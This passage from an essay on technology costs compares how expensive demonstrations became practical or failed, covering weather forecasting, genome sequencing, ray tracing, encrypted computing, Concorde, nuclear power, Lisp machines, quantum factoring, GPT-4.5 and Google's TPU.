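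Other countries could read about the ENIAC forecasts in 1950, but they started their own services years apart. By Yang's dates, Sweden began in 1954, Japan in 1959, Canada in 1963 and the United Kingdom in 1965. Japan and Canada each began in the year their weather service got its own computer. The British service first borrowed a machine from Lyons, a catering company that had built it for its own business. In 1959 the service bought a computer about a fortieth as fast as the one Japan installed that year, and it began regular forecasts only after it had a better machine and a new director who insisted on them. News of the demonstration reached all these countries at about the same time, so the differences must have come from computers, budgets and management.

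Weather services could still have lowered the cost of computing by buying fast computers, and their purchases did matter to some manufacturers. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, went first to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for a six-month trial. NCAR, an American centre for atmospheric research, became the first official customer, paying $8.86 million in 1977. According to NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*, the manufacturer had no revenue until NCAR accepted the machine, and its programmers spent the second half of 1977 at the centre working on the software. *Cray 1S* (2021) lists the European weather centre in Reading as the recipient of another of the first nine machines.

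Weapons designers and codebreakers were more important customers than weather services. The National Research Council describes them as the main sponsors of the fastest American computers in the 1950s. All 19 of IBM's 701s went to defence customers, counting the joint forecasting unit, which was partly military. *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories* also concludes that the weapons laboratories played a major part in shaping the supercomputer. If weather services had bought nothing, fast computers would probably have arrived only a little later.

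Forecasters used the extra speed to run more detailed models rather than to save money. Shuman wrote in 1979 that American weather computers were about 600 times faster than the IBM 701, yet the forecasts took about as long to run as before. The weather service had replaced its model of a single layer of air with one of five to ten layers, and used a finer grid. The original 1950 forecast did become almost free to run, but through no effort of the weather services. The Nokia phone, which wasn't built to forecast the weather, had by Lynch and Lynch's estimate about as much raw computing power as a Cray-1 while using 1.5 watts instead of 115,000.

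More recently, the physics-based forecasting system, which takes a lot of computing to run, has helped people build one that takes much less. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that the European weather centre (ECMWF) trained in about three days. It produces a 10-day forecast in two and a half minutes on one A100. In July 2025 the centre put into service a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time to show the range of possible outcomes. ECMWF (2025) says that this version uses about 1,000 times less energy than the physics-based system. That comparison overstates the network's advantage, because its grid points are 31 kilometres apart and the physics-based system's are 9 kilometres apart, so the network has about a twelfth as many points in each layer of air. NOAA's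 AI model needs 0.3% of the computing of the model it works alongside, though the agency's estimates of savings leave out training, as CBS News reports.

The European network was trained on global weather maps covering 1979 to 2022, in which the centre had used its physics-based models to fill the gaps left by weather stations and satellites. The network also needs the physics-based system to work out the current state of the atmosphere before each forecast. This fits the input explanation well, because without the physics-based system, which needs more computing power, the network would have had neither its training data nor a starting point for its forecasts.

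### Genome sequencing

The Human Genome Project, an international effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, read nearly all of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. Its budget of close to $3 billion also covered maps, new methods and the genomes of other species. ITIF (2018), a technology policy think tank, puts the cost of the first genome itself at $300 million, most of it from the US National Institutes of Health.

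One of those institutes, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), has published the cost, from 2001 onwards, of sequencing a genome at the centres it funds. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the series, gives $95 million for September 2001. The figures exclude developing new machines and most of the work of interpreting the results. The last column below is calculated from the first and last cost in each period.

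| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2008 | $7.1 million | $340,000 | under 3 months |
| October 2008 to January 2012 | $340,000 | $7,700 | 7 months |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | $7,700 | $525 | 32 months |

Until 2007 the centres used refined versions of a method from the 1970s, and each machine read about a hundred DNA fragments at a time. They then switched to machines that read hundreds of thousands or millions of fragments at once. ITIF also credits fluorescent labels and software that pieces fragments together, but the Human Genome Project had already used both, so neither explains a sudden break in 2008.

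If the old trend had continued, with the cost halving every 20 months, it would have reached $1,500 in about 2027. ITIF's figures show it at that price in 2016, so the new machines saved roughly eleven years. The old trend would probably have slowed, though, because engineers were running out of ways to improve a method that was already thirty years old, so the actual saving may have been larger.

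In 2004 NHGRI started a grant programme for technology that would bring the cost of a genome down to $100,000 and eventually to $1,000. It spent roughly $200 million over the next ten years. The grants probably came too late to start the fall in cost, though people often credit the programme with it. Solexa and 454 Life Sciences, the companies that sold the first of the new machines, dated from 1998 and 2000, and 454's machine went on sale in 2005, about a year after the first grants. The grants may have prolonged the fall, since the two companies and their rivals went on improving their machines for years.

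The companies also started before the Human Genome Project had finished, so its success can't have persuaded their founders. By 1995 researchers had sequenced the whole genome of a bacterium, and few people doubted that they could sequence a human one with enough money and time, so completing it did little to change the odds of success. The project's existence mattered more, because it had been a large buyer of sequencing since 1990 and suggested that biologists would want many more genomes after the first. This supports the incentive explanation, although the incentive was expected demand, which existed well before the demonstration.

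The finished genome also made the new machines much more useful. The old method read stretches of 500 letters or more, while Solexa's first machine read about 35 at a time. Human DNA contains many long repeated passages, so software can't reliably assemble a whole genome from pieces that short. But it can find where each piece belongs in an already assembled genome and note the differences. Most of the cheap genomes in the later figures therefore depended on the expensive first one. Some of the fall in cost after 2007 comes from the task becoming easier, since comparing a person's DNA with a known sequence takes less information than working out the sequence from scratch.

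### Ray tracing

A ray-tracing program finds the colour of each pixel by following light backwards. It sends a ray from the viewer's eye through the pixel to the first surface it hits, then sends more rays from there towards lamps and reflected objects. According to *An Introduction to Ray Tracing*, researchers tried this in the early 1960s and mostly gave it up, because computers were too slow to make pictures that looked better than those from methods that needed less computation.

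Turner Whitted revived ray tracing at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. His 1980 paper, *An Improved Illumination Model for Shaded Display*, showed how to follow rays from one shiny or transparent surface to the next. He told Techgage in *The Path To Real-Time Ray Tracing* that his picture of spheres above a checkerboard took 74 minutes to draw on a VAX-11/780, a refrigerator-sized computer that ran about a million instructions per second. The picture had 640 × 480 pixels, so each pixel took about a seventieth of a second.

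A game needs at least 30 pictures a second, so drawing Whitted's scene in real time required a speedup of

74 × 60 × 30 = 133,200

which is about 17 doublings. A Bell Labs executive once asked Whitted over lunch what it would take. In an account on Nvidia's blog, Whitted recalls proposing an array of Cray supercomputers, one for each pixel. At the price NCAR had paid, 307,200 of them would have cost $2.7 trillion. The alternative was to wait. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, one machine would be fast enough by about 2005, and if they doubled every two years, by about 2013.

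The actual timing was close to this. In 2004 a student, Daniel Pohl, ran a ray-traced version of the game Quake 3 on about twenty networked PCs, and by the end of that decade a single graphics card could draw simple scenes like Whitted's in real time. General hardware progress is enough to explain most of this improvement.

Better algorithms became more important as scenes grew more complicated. A simple program tests every ray against every object. Researchers, including Whitted himself, put objects into boxes and those boxes into larger boxes, so that a program could skip everything inside a box if the ray missed it. For a scene of a million triangles, a well-built set of boxes reduces the tests per ray from a million to a few dozen. Whitted also found an early way to take fewer samples. With a submission deadline close, he estimated that smoothing the jagged edges in his pictures with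 16 samples per pixel would take too long. Within a couple of hours he had changed the program to take extra samples only where the picture needed them.

In 1986 James Kajiya of the California Institute of Technology introduced path tracing, a more demanding method that also captures the soft light bouncing between dull surfaces. It follows many random paths from each pixel and averages the results. The random error, visible as grain, shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so halving it takes four times as much work. Kajiya's small test pictures took hours on an IBM mainframe.

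Film studios were the first to find path tracing practical, because they can spend hours computing a single frame. Sony's *Monster House* (2006) used it throughout. Games have only a sixtieth or a thirtieth of a second to draw each frame, and they already had a good alternative. Ordinary graphics chips draw a scene by projecting its triangles onto the screen and imitating shadows and reflections. Better hardware improved these pictures too, so the standard that ray tracing had to beat kept rising. Small companies and university groups built special ray-tracing chips in the 2000s, but few people bought them.

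In 2018 Nvidia added circuits to its consumer graphics chips that test rays against boxes and triangles. The first cards cost from about $500 to $1,200. Nvidia claimed that the fastest could trace about 10 billion rays a second, up from about 1.1 billion for its predecessor. At 60 pictures a second on an ordinary high-definition screen, 10 billion rays a second is at most 80 per pixel, and far fewer in practice because the chip also has to work out colours and materials. Games therefore mostly used ray tracing for shadows and reflections and drew everything else the old way. They traced a few rays per pixel and used software to clean up the resulting grain.

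The special circuits brought a ninefold gain, about three doublings, which would have taken five to six years at the pace of general hardware. Nvidia got its methods from the demonstrations of 1980 and 1986, but it could add the circuits at low risk because it was already selling millions of chips for ordinary games. Ray tracing alone had not supported such a business in almost forty years.

### Computing on encrypted data

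A company that wants another firm to process its data usually has to let that firm read it. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) avoids this. The company sends encrypted data, the other firm computes on it without decrypting it, and the company decrypts the answer. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos proposed the idea in 1978, but cryptographers did not know whether it was possible until Craig Gentry, a doctoral student at Stanford, showed in 2009 that it was.

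The main obstacle is noise, a small random error in each encrypted value that keeps it secure but grows with every operation. Suppose the error starts at 10, each multiplication squares it, and decryption fails once it passes 100 million. Three multiplications in a row raise the error to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, so the computation has to stop there. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, encrypts the noisy value a second time and runs the decryption procedure underneath that second layer. This removes the old error without revealing the data and adds only a modest new one, so the computation can continue. But it means running a whole decryption in encrypted form every few steps.

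Gentry's thesis contained a method and a proof, and in 2011 he and Shai Halevi published the first full implementation. One bootstrapping step took 30 minutes at the largest setting they tried, and the public key filled 2.3 gigabytes. In 2015 Léo Ducas and Daniele Micciancio brought a step below one second, and a year later Ilaria Chillotti and three colleagues brought it below a tenth of a second, an 18,000-fold gain in about five years. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, hardware would account for about a tenfold gain and better methods for the remaining 1,800-fold. The comparison is rough because the schemes differ in design and in how much security they provide. Gentry and Halevi's implementation took only 30 seconds per step at its smallest setting, which was not secure, and the gain from that baseline is 300-fold.

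Even 300-fold is far more than hardware could have provided, and most of the work came soon after Gentry's proof. Cryptographers had discussed the problem for thirty years, but most had stayed away from it. After 2009 many began working on it, and by 2011 Zvika Brakerski and Vinod Vaikuntanathan had built a scheme that kept Gentry's idea of bootstrapping but used different mathematics. The later fast schemes draw more on their approach than on Gentry's construction. Researchers could be expected to take up a problem after learning that it has a solution, and nobody needed to run Gentry's slow program to find the faster ones.

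Universities, IBM and the American government paid for this research when hardly anyone was buying, so private demand can't explain much of it. In 2021 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a programme to build special chips for FHE. A DARPA manager estimated at the time that computing on encrypted data was about a million times slower than on ordinary data.

In early 2026, Intel showed Heracles, a chip from that programme. The Stack describes it as the result of five years' work. 3DTested reports that it was between 1,074 and 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel server processor on seven basic operations. In Intel's demonstration, a voter checks that a database has recorded their ballot correctly without anyone else being able to read it. Heracles did this in 14 microseconds and the server processor in 15 milliseconds, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news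 site for programmers. At those speeds, checking 100 million ballots would take Heracles 23 minutes and the server processor 17 days. The same summary lists four other companies building chips for FHE, including Niobium Microsystems and Optalysys.

If the million-to-one estimate still held and Heracles sped up a whole application as much as it does the basic operations, encrypted computing would be about 200 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computing. Trusting the firm that processes the data adds no computation, so anyone who is not forced to keep data secret would accept very little slowdown. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls the chip more of a proof of concept than a useful product, because few people run such computations today. Homomorphic encryption does have some narrow uses. Since 2024, Apple has used it to let iPhones look up an unknown caller in a company's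 database without revealing the number. A lookup needs so few multiplications in a row that the phone and the database can skip bootstrapping.

### Which explanation fits each case?

Ray tracing is the clearest example of a background trend. Most of the speedup that Whitted's scene needed came from faster general-purpose hardware, about when one could have predicted in 1980. The incentive explanation covers some of the algorithms and the final ninefold gain from special circuits, but demand for games that didn't use ray tracing had funded the chips to which Nvidia added those circuits.

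Weather forecasting also depended mainly on a background trend, since the machine that made it practical was under construction before anyone had made a successful computer forecast. The ENIAC demonstration led weather forecasters to use computers that defence agencies were already paying for sooner than they otherwise would have. In 1950, plans for new computers would have helped predict when computer forecasts would become affordable. Knowing which weather services had the money and were willing to spend it would have been more useful for predicting which country would use them first. The AI forecasts of the 2020s fit the input explanation, because the expensive system supplied their training data.

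All three explanations help account for the falling cost of genome sequencing. Costs were already halving every 20 months before the new machines arrived, expected demand drew in the companies that built those machines, and the first genome was an input to most of the later ones. The evidence is strongest for the input explanation, because a laboratory without the reference genome could not have made the same use of 35-letter fragments. It is hard to say how much of the faster decline came from the grants and how much from private investment.

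FHE fits the incentive explanation best, though the reward was mostly scientific credit and public funding. Serious progress began only after Gentry's proof, and other groups soon overtook him using different methods. FHE is also the only one of the four tasks that remains impractical for most purposes, so a demonstration can attract much successful research and the task can still require too much computation.

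The cases differ in how much each task relied on technology that other people were already improving. Weather forecasting and ray tracing needed enormous amounts of ordinary arithmetic, but so did weapons design, business software and games, so success in forecasting or ray tracing added little to the reasons for building faster computers. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which one successful application out of ten barely changed the case for a cheaper chip. Genome sequencing and FHE needed techniques that were useful for little else, so nobody would have developed them without an interest in the task itself.

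## Which costly demonstrations never became practical, and why?

Weather forecasting, genome sequencing and ray tracing are well known because they became routine. A collection of examples from the history of technology will therefore contain mostly successes, even if most costly demonstrations never become practical. Suppose there are 100 such demonstrations and 20 of the tasks later become practical. If people remember 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they remember 18 successes and 8 failures. The success rate among the demonstrations they remember is 69%, compared with 20% among all 100.

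To measure how often costly demonstrations become practical, a researcher would need a list of them made before the outcomes were known. Medicine has such lists because companies register their clinical trials in advance, and roughly one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market. Nobody seems to have made a comparable list of technologies that worked but cost too much, so the base rate is unknown. The cost histories that economists use to study learning curves can't substitute for such a list, because a product needs years of sales before it has a cost history.

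The number of failures depends on how long we wait before counting them. Twenty years after Whitted's picture, games still didn't use ray tracing, so a list compiled in 2000 would have counted it as a failure. We therefore can't estimate the odds of success from the failures either, but they do show what keeps costs from falling.

### Concorde

Concorde, an airliner that Britain and France developed together, carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. *Concorde History* puts the cost of developing and building the first four aircraft at about £1.134 billion, all paid by the two governments. The manufacturers built 20 aircraft, and 14 entered airline service. Airlines had held options on more than 70, but only the two countries' national airlines bought any.

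On early figures, flying Concorde across the Atlantic cost only about a third more per seat than flying a Boeing 707. According to Travel Radar, an hour's flying in 1972 cost $3,800 for Concorde and $1,835 for the 707. Concorde made the crossing in about three and a half hours and the 707 in about seven and a half, so a crossing cost $13,000 to $14,000 in either. The cost per seat was higher on Concorde because it had 100 seats, compared with about 140 on the 707.

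The much larger Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970, then lowered the cost of an ordinary seat. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. The blogger controllabledelay, in *Why Concorde Failed*, gives Concorde 15.8 passenger-miles per gallon and the 747 46.4, so a Concorde passenger used nearly three times as much fuel per mile.

An aircraft in level flight needs enough thrust to balance its drag. At cruising speed, Concorde's wings gave about 7 units of lift for each unit of drag, and a 747's give about 17, so Concorde needed about 2.4 times as much work to carry each tonne a mile. Engineers could do little about this. A better shape reduces drag somewhat, but a supersonic aircraft always makes shock waves, which add drag.

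Some people did pay for Concorde's speed. Travel Radar gives the return fare from London to New York in 1983 as £2,399, about 21% more than first class on an ordinary airliner, and British Airways made a profit on Concorde for a time. But there were few such passengers, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, which ruled out most routes. The manufacturers also built too few Concordes to learn much about building them with less labour. At the rate Arrow gave for airframes, the twentieth Concorde would take 37% as much labour as the first, whereas the 1,500th Boeing 747 would take less than 9% as much as the first 747.

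Concorde shows that a demonstration can make investors less optimistic. It proved that the engineering worked, which raised the chance of success in the funding rule *p* × *s* × *N* > *K*, but it also showed airlines how few people would buy tickets, which lowered *N*.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power did become practical, and it supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. It is also the best-known technology whose cost seems to have risen with experience. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), the energy researcher Arnulf Grubler estimated that a kilowatt of capacity in French reactors built after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much, after inflation, as in those of 1974. He called this negative learning by doing. France should have been a favourable case, since it had central planning, standard designs, stable regulation and short construction times.

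Grubler did not have official construction costs, which the French Court of Auditors published only in 2012. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* used the new figures and concluded that earlier studies had overstated the increase in costs. By the auditors' count, the cost per kilowatt roughly doubled between the first of the plants, Fessenheim, and the most expensive, Chooz. Larger reactors cost more, but costs fell as builders repeated the same size and type.

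The French builders may therefore have learned from experience but lost some of the benefit each time they changed the design. Of the 58 reactors, 34 were of the first size, 20 of the second and four of the last. Four reactors allow two doublings of experience. Memory-chip makers also carried little experience from one generation to the next, but they sold millions of chips in each generation, which allowed many more doublings.

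The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* argues that nuclear power does not have to get more expensive as countries build more of it. The institute supports nuclear power, but there is evidence for its view. Jessica Lovering and two colleagues published a study of 349 reactors in seven countries in 2016 and found that costs had fallen in South Korea. Grubler and other critics objected that outsiders could not check the Korean figures and that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction.

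If a builder spends evenly over five years and borrows at 7%, interest adds about 19% to the cost by the time the plant opens. Over ten years it adds about 43%. A country could cut its construction cost before interest by a tenth and still pay more for each plant if construction took twice as long.

The safest conclusion is that repeating a design gets cheaper with experience, but the saving can be smaller than the cost of changes made between designs. Some of those changes made reactors safer or larger, so part of the cost increase paid for a different product. Even so, anyone who forecast reactor costs in 1974 with an ordinary learning curve would have been badly wrong.

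### Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation

In the 1970s engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built computers specially for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. Whether a value in a Lisp program is a whole number, a fraction or a list often isn't settled until the program runs, so the program has to check before it can add two values. An ordinary processor of the time needed several instructions for the check. A Lisp machine stored a small tag with each value and checked the tags while it did the addition.

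Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. began selling Lisp machines in the early 1980s. By 1988, customers had bought only about 7,000 of them across all makes, and cheaper general-purpose workstations ran Lisp well enough. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics did in 1993.

The arithmetic was against them from the start. General-purpose microprocessors became about 50% faster each year in this period. If a special machine begins with a fivefold lead and doesn't improve, its lead lasts

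ln 5 ÷ ln 1.5 = 4 years

To keep its lead, the maker of a specialized machine has to pay for new designs as often as general-purpose firms do. If a new design costs $50 million, it adds about $7,100 to the cost of each machine when 7,000 are made, but $50 to the cost of each chip when a million are made. Better compilers also removed part of the specialized machine's lead by eliminating some unnecessary checks.

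Japan's government made a larger bet of the same kind with its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and spent more than ¥50 billion, roughly $400 million, over a decade. It aimed to build highly parallel computers that worked by logical deduction and could hold conversations and translate languages. By 1992 its engineers had working machines, the largest with 512 processors, but hardly anyone outside the project wanted them. A follow-on project rewrote the main programming language to run on ordinary computers.

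In both cases, special hardware lost to general-purpose chips. Running Lisp at high speed became cheap within a few years because computing was getting cheaper anyway, but conversation and translation took decades and came from neural networks instead of deduction. The Fifth Generation engineers had built fast deduction machines without showing that fast deduction would produce conversation, so cheaper hardware alone could not have rescued the project.

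### Factoring on a quantum computer

RSA, a widely used encryption system, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do this efficiently. No useful quantum computer existed then, and none has yet factored a number anywhere near the size RSA usually uses, which is 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. Shor, like Gentry in his thesis on encrypted computing, proved that a task was possible without performing it.

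The obstacle is errors in operations on qubits, which store a quantum computer's information. The usual estimates assume that one operation in every 1,000 goes wrong. Engineers would therefore have to spread each reliable "logical" qubit over hundreds of physical ones or more, so researchers measure the resources an attack needs mainly in physical qubits.

Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the attack would need about a billion qubits. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million. Gidney (2025) kept the 2019 assumptions and got it below a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*. Sharma and Lau (2026) give the newest estimate for his hardware model in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*. The last column of the table shows the machine's size multiplied by its running time.

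| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Million qubit-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler, 2012 | 1 billion | about 1 day | about 25,000 |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 160 |
| Gidney, 2025 | 900,000 | 5 days | 107 |
| Sharma and Lau, 2026, small machine | under 1 million | 2.7 days | under 65 |
| Sharma and Lau, 2026, fast machine | 3.2 million | 16 hours | 51 |

Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the total work more than a hundredfold. Gidney's later design instead uses about a twentieth of the qubits but runs about 15 times as long, which is a good trade when nobody can build the larger machine. Google's Willow chip of 2024 has 105 qubits. If that number doubled every two years, Google would reach the 20 million qubits the earlier design needs in about 35 years and the 900,000 Gidney's needs in about 26, so his paper would bring the attack nine years closer. Nobody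 knows the real doubling time, and the qubits also have to work together reliably at that scale.

Much of Gidney's saving comes from a method that the French researchers Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher published in 2024. The computer works with the remainders of an enormous number after division by many small primes, instead of holding the number itself. The number 99, for example, leaves 8 when divided by 13 and 14 when divided by 17, and no other whole number below 221 leaves that pair. Each remainder fits in a small workspace, which the computer can reuse for the next prime. The original method needed about 2 trillion of the most resource-intensive logical operations, and Gidney reduced this to 6.5 billion. He also packed each idle logical qubit into 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352.

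Sharma and Lau noticed that the computer uses the same part of the input to look up table entries for thousands of primes. One lookup can therefore retrieve the entries for several primes, though this requires a few more logical qubits.

Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) changes those assumptions and estimates that fewer than 100,000 qubits running for a month would be enough. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, doubt that this machine would be easier to build. Each qubit would need connections to ten others, some of them far away, and nobody has found an efficient way to process the machine's error signals. Babbush and colleagues work at Google, which is developing the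 simpler kind of machine, but their objections concern specific engineering problems.

The history supports the claim that impractical demonstrations lead to research. After Shor's proof, researchers worked on the problem for three decades without a machine or a paying customer. Whether their work will make the algorithm practical remains open, because so far they have reduced only the estimated resources needed to run it.

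The commercial case for early quantum computers is also weak. A machine with a tenth of the necessary qubits can't break a tenth of the world's RSA keys. By Gidney's count, one with about half the logical qubits could factor 1,024-bit numbers, but keys of that size are already obsolete and can be attacked in other ways. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor them, while 2,048-bit keys remain secure. Developers therefore have to justify the early machines by other uses, such as chemistry, or by prestige.

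Fear of quantum attacks on encryption is meanwhile making such attacks less useful. A US executive order of June 2026 requires agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant encryption by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, and the rest by 2035, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). A machine that arrives in 2040 could decrypt few new secret messages, although it could still decrypt those that spies had recorded years earlier.

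AI may also provide a different way to attack encryption. American agencies announced in December 2026 that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use, according to Matishak and Martin. The agencies did not name the systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that a British official confirmed the discovery but declined to say whether it involved quantum computers.

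### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large language model, on 27 February 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists the API price for developers as $75 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $150 per million tokens of output. On 14 April, the company launched GPT-4.1 at $2 and $8 for the same amounts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* says developers had three months to stop using GPT-4.5 because GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key abilities at much lower cost and with less delay.

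OpenAI's own results mostly support this. The table also includes o3-mini, a small reasoning model that the company released four weeks before GPT-4.5.

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $75, $150 | $2, $8 | $1.10, $4.40 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 48.1% | 87.3% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 54.6% | 49.3% |
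| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 69.5% | 66.3% | 77.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.8% | 90.2% | 86.9% |
| Hard instructions (OpenAI's internal test) | 54.0% | 49.1% | 50.0% |

GPT-4.5 was still the best of the three at following hard instructions, and slightly ahead on general knowledge. But for mathematics and software, o3-mini was already available as a cheaper substitute when GPT-4.5 went on sale. Reasoning models like o3-mini write many more tokens per answer, but at these prices o3-mini would have to write more than 34 times as many as GPT-4.5 for its output to cost more.

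Some users valued abilities that these tests don't measure. OpenAI promised to carry GPT-4.5's creativity, writing quality, humour and nuance into later models. VentureBeat reported anguish among developers as the shutdown approached. After GPT-5 appeared, a user insisted on OpenAI's forum that GPT-5 could not replace GPT-4.5 for writing. These complaints come from people who cared enough to post, so they don't show how many users noticed a loss.

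Paying subscribers could still choose GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for another year. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* scheduled its retirement from ChatGPT for 27 June 2026 and listed it among several older models with limited usage. Subscribers did not pay by the token, so the low usage suggests price was not the only reason people had stopped using it.

On this evidence, cheaper models took over most of what GPT-4.5 could do, though its advantage in writing may have been lost for a while. Its release can't have prompted the work on GPT-4.1, because the 46 days between the two releases were too short to develop a model. But OpenAI had GPT-4.5 before releasing it, so it could have used the large model to help make the smaller one.

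### Why some costs stay too high

Physical limits set a minimum cost that research can't reduce, but that minimum prevents a technology from spreading only if it is more than users will pay. Coal power reached a minimum cost set by the price of coal, and people kept buying the electricity. Concorde's fuel cost more than most travellers would pay for speed, though some first-class passengers would pay it. The size of a technology's market therefore has to be estimated at its minimum cost.

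Technologies also do better when each small improvement attracts some new customers. Film studios could wait hours for a ray-traced frame, so they used the method long before games could. A sequencing machine too expensive for human genomes could still be profitable for sequencing bacteria. Small improvements in quantum factoring attract no new customers, and a reactor builder has to finish one very expensive plant before trying an improvement in the next. AI models usually have this advantage, since even a modest price cut makes some new uses worthwhile.

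A cheaper substitute is harder to allow for, because it keeps improving. If the cost of a task halves every *h* years and the cost of the alternative halves every *k* years, the wait becomes

*T* = log₂(*C* ÷ *P*) ÷ (1 ÷ *h* − 1 ÷ *k*)

where *C* and *P* are the two costs at the start. Suppose the new method costs 16 times as much as the old one and its cost halves every two years. If the old method never gets cheaper, the wait is eight years. If its cost halves every three years, the wait is 24 years, and if it halves every two years, the new method never catches up.

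A forecaster who cares about the task rather than a particular machine can count the substitute as a success. Programmers who wanted fast Lisp got it, and most developers who wanted what GPT-4.5 offered got that too. A company that had invested in the expensive version would see the same events as a failure.

These conditions come from a few cases whose outcomes are already known, so they are more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. In 1990, both Lisp machines and ray tracing faced a cheaper rival that was improving quickly. Lisp machines disappeared, while ray tracing survived because film studios could use it as it was and because it could run on chips that other customers had paid for.

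## How did deep learning come to have its own chips?

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began on chips whose development other customers had paid for. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, trained a network to recognise what was in photographs, using a computer with two Nvidia graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), he adjusted and retrained the network for a year until it beat its competitors.

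Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the network, later named AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million images. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right answer for 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the next-best entry. According to Hsu, almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

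AlexNet was a cheap demonstration, trained in less than a week on graphics cards that gamers bought for about $500 each. Google's demonstration a few months earlier was much more expensive, using 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) compares this with work about a year later, when researchers did the same task on a few machines with GPUs. The cost fell because they moved the work to hardware that was already on sale.

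### Chips paid for by video games

A GPU draws a scene by doing the same small calculation for thousands of points at once. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, which also breaks down into many small, independent calculations. An ordinary processor does only a few such calculations at a time.

Deep learning was too small a market to have paid for these GPUs. Nvidia's *2013 annual report* (2013) describes gamers as the company's first customers and the first to receive its newest design. Even in the fiscal year that ended in January 2015, Nvidia sold only $279 million of its Tesla accelerators, the GPUs it made for data centres, according to The Next Platform. That was 6% of the company's revenue for the year, which Electronics360's *Nvidia Rides Gaming Market to Big Boost in Sales* (2015) puts at $4.68 billion. Many of the accelerators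 went to scientists running simulations.

Deep learning came to run on GPUs partly because Nvidia had been looking for new uses for its chips, even if it didn't foresee this one. Nvidia spent years making its GPUs usable for work other than graphics, and in 2007 it released CUDA, a system for programming them, mainly for scientists and engineers. The few researchers who had run neural networks on GPUs before then had to write their arithmetic as drawing instructions, but Krizhevsky could write AlexNet in CUDA.

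### Google's three minutes of voice search

Google provides the clearest case of expected demand leading to a new chip. Its engineers began discussing special chips for its data centres in 2006. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) explain in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that Google held off because only a few programs could have used such chips, and it could run those on its spare computers virtually for free.

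By 2013, Google had good reason to use neural networks in voice search, because they had cut the word error rate in speech recognition by 30% compared with older methods, the biggest gain in 20 years. Its engineers worked out what would happen if people talked to their phones for three minutes a day. *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024) quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, recalling that the estimate covered hundreds of millions of people. With 300 million users, an average of about 625,000 would be talking at once, and more at busy times.

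Accounts of the resulting shortfall differ. Google would have had to double its data centres' capacity according to Jouppi and colleagues, its number of computers according to Dean, and its number of data centres according to Jouppi (2017) in *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) put the need at twice the whole fleet in their slides for a June talk, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, and at two to three times the whole fleet in an August talk with the same title. It is unclear whether these multiples include the computers Google already had, so the shortfall was somewhere between one and three times the existing fleet.

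Google wanted a chip that could run trained networks with ten times the performance of a GPU for the same money. It first tried FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture, but dropped them because GPUs were faster. It then designed its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and had it working in data centres within 15 months. According to figures Hooker cites, a new chip usually takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. Google continued to buy GPUs for training.

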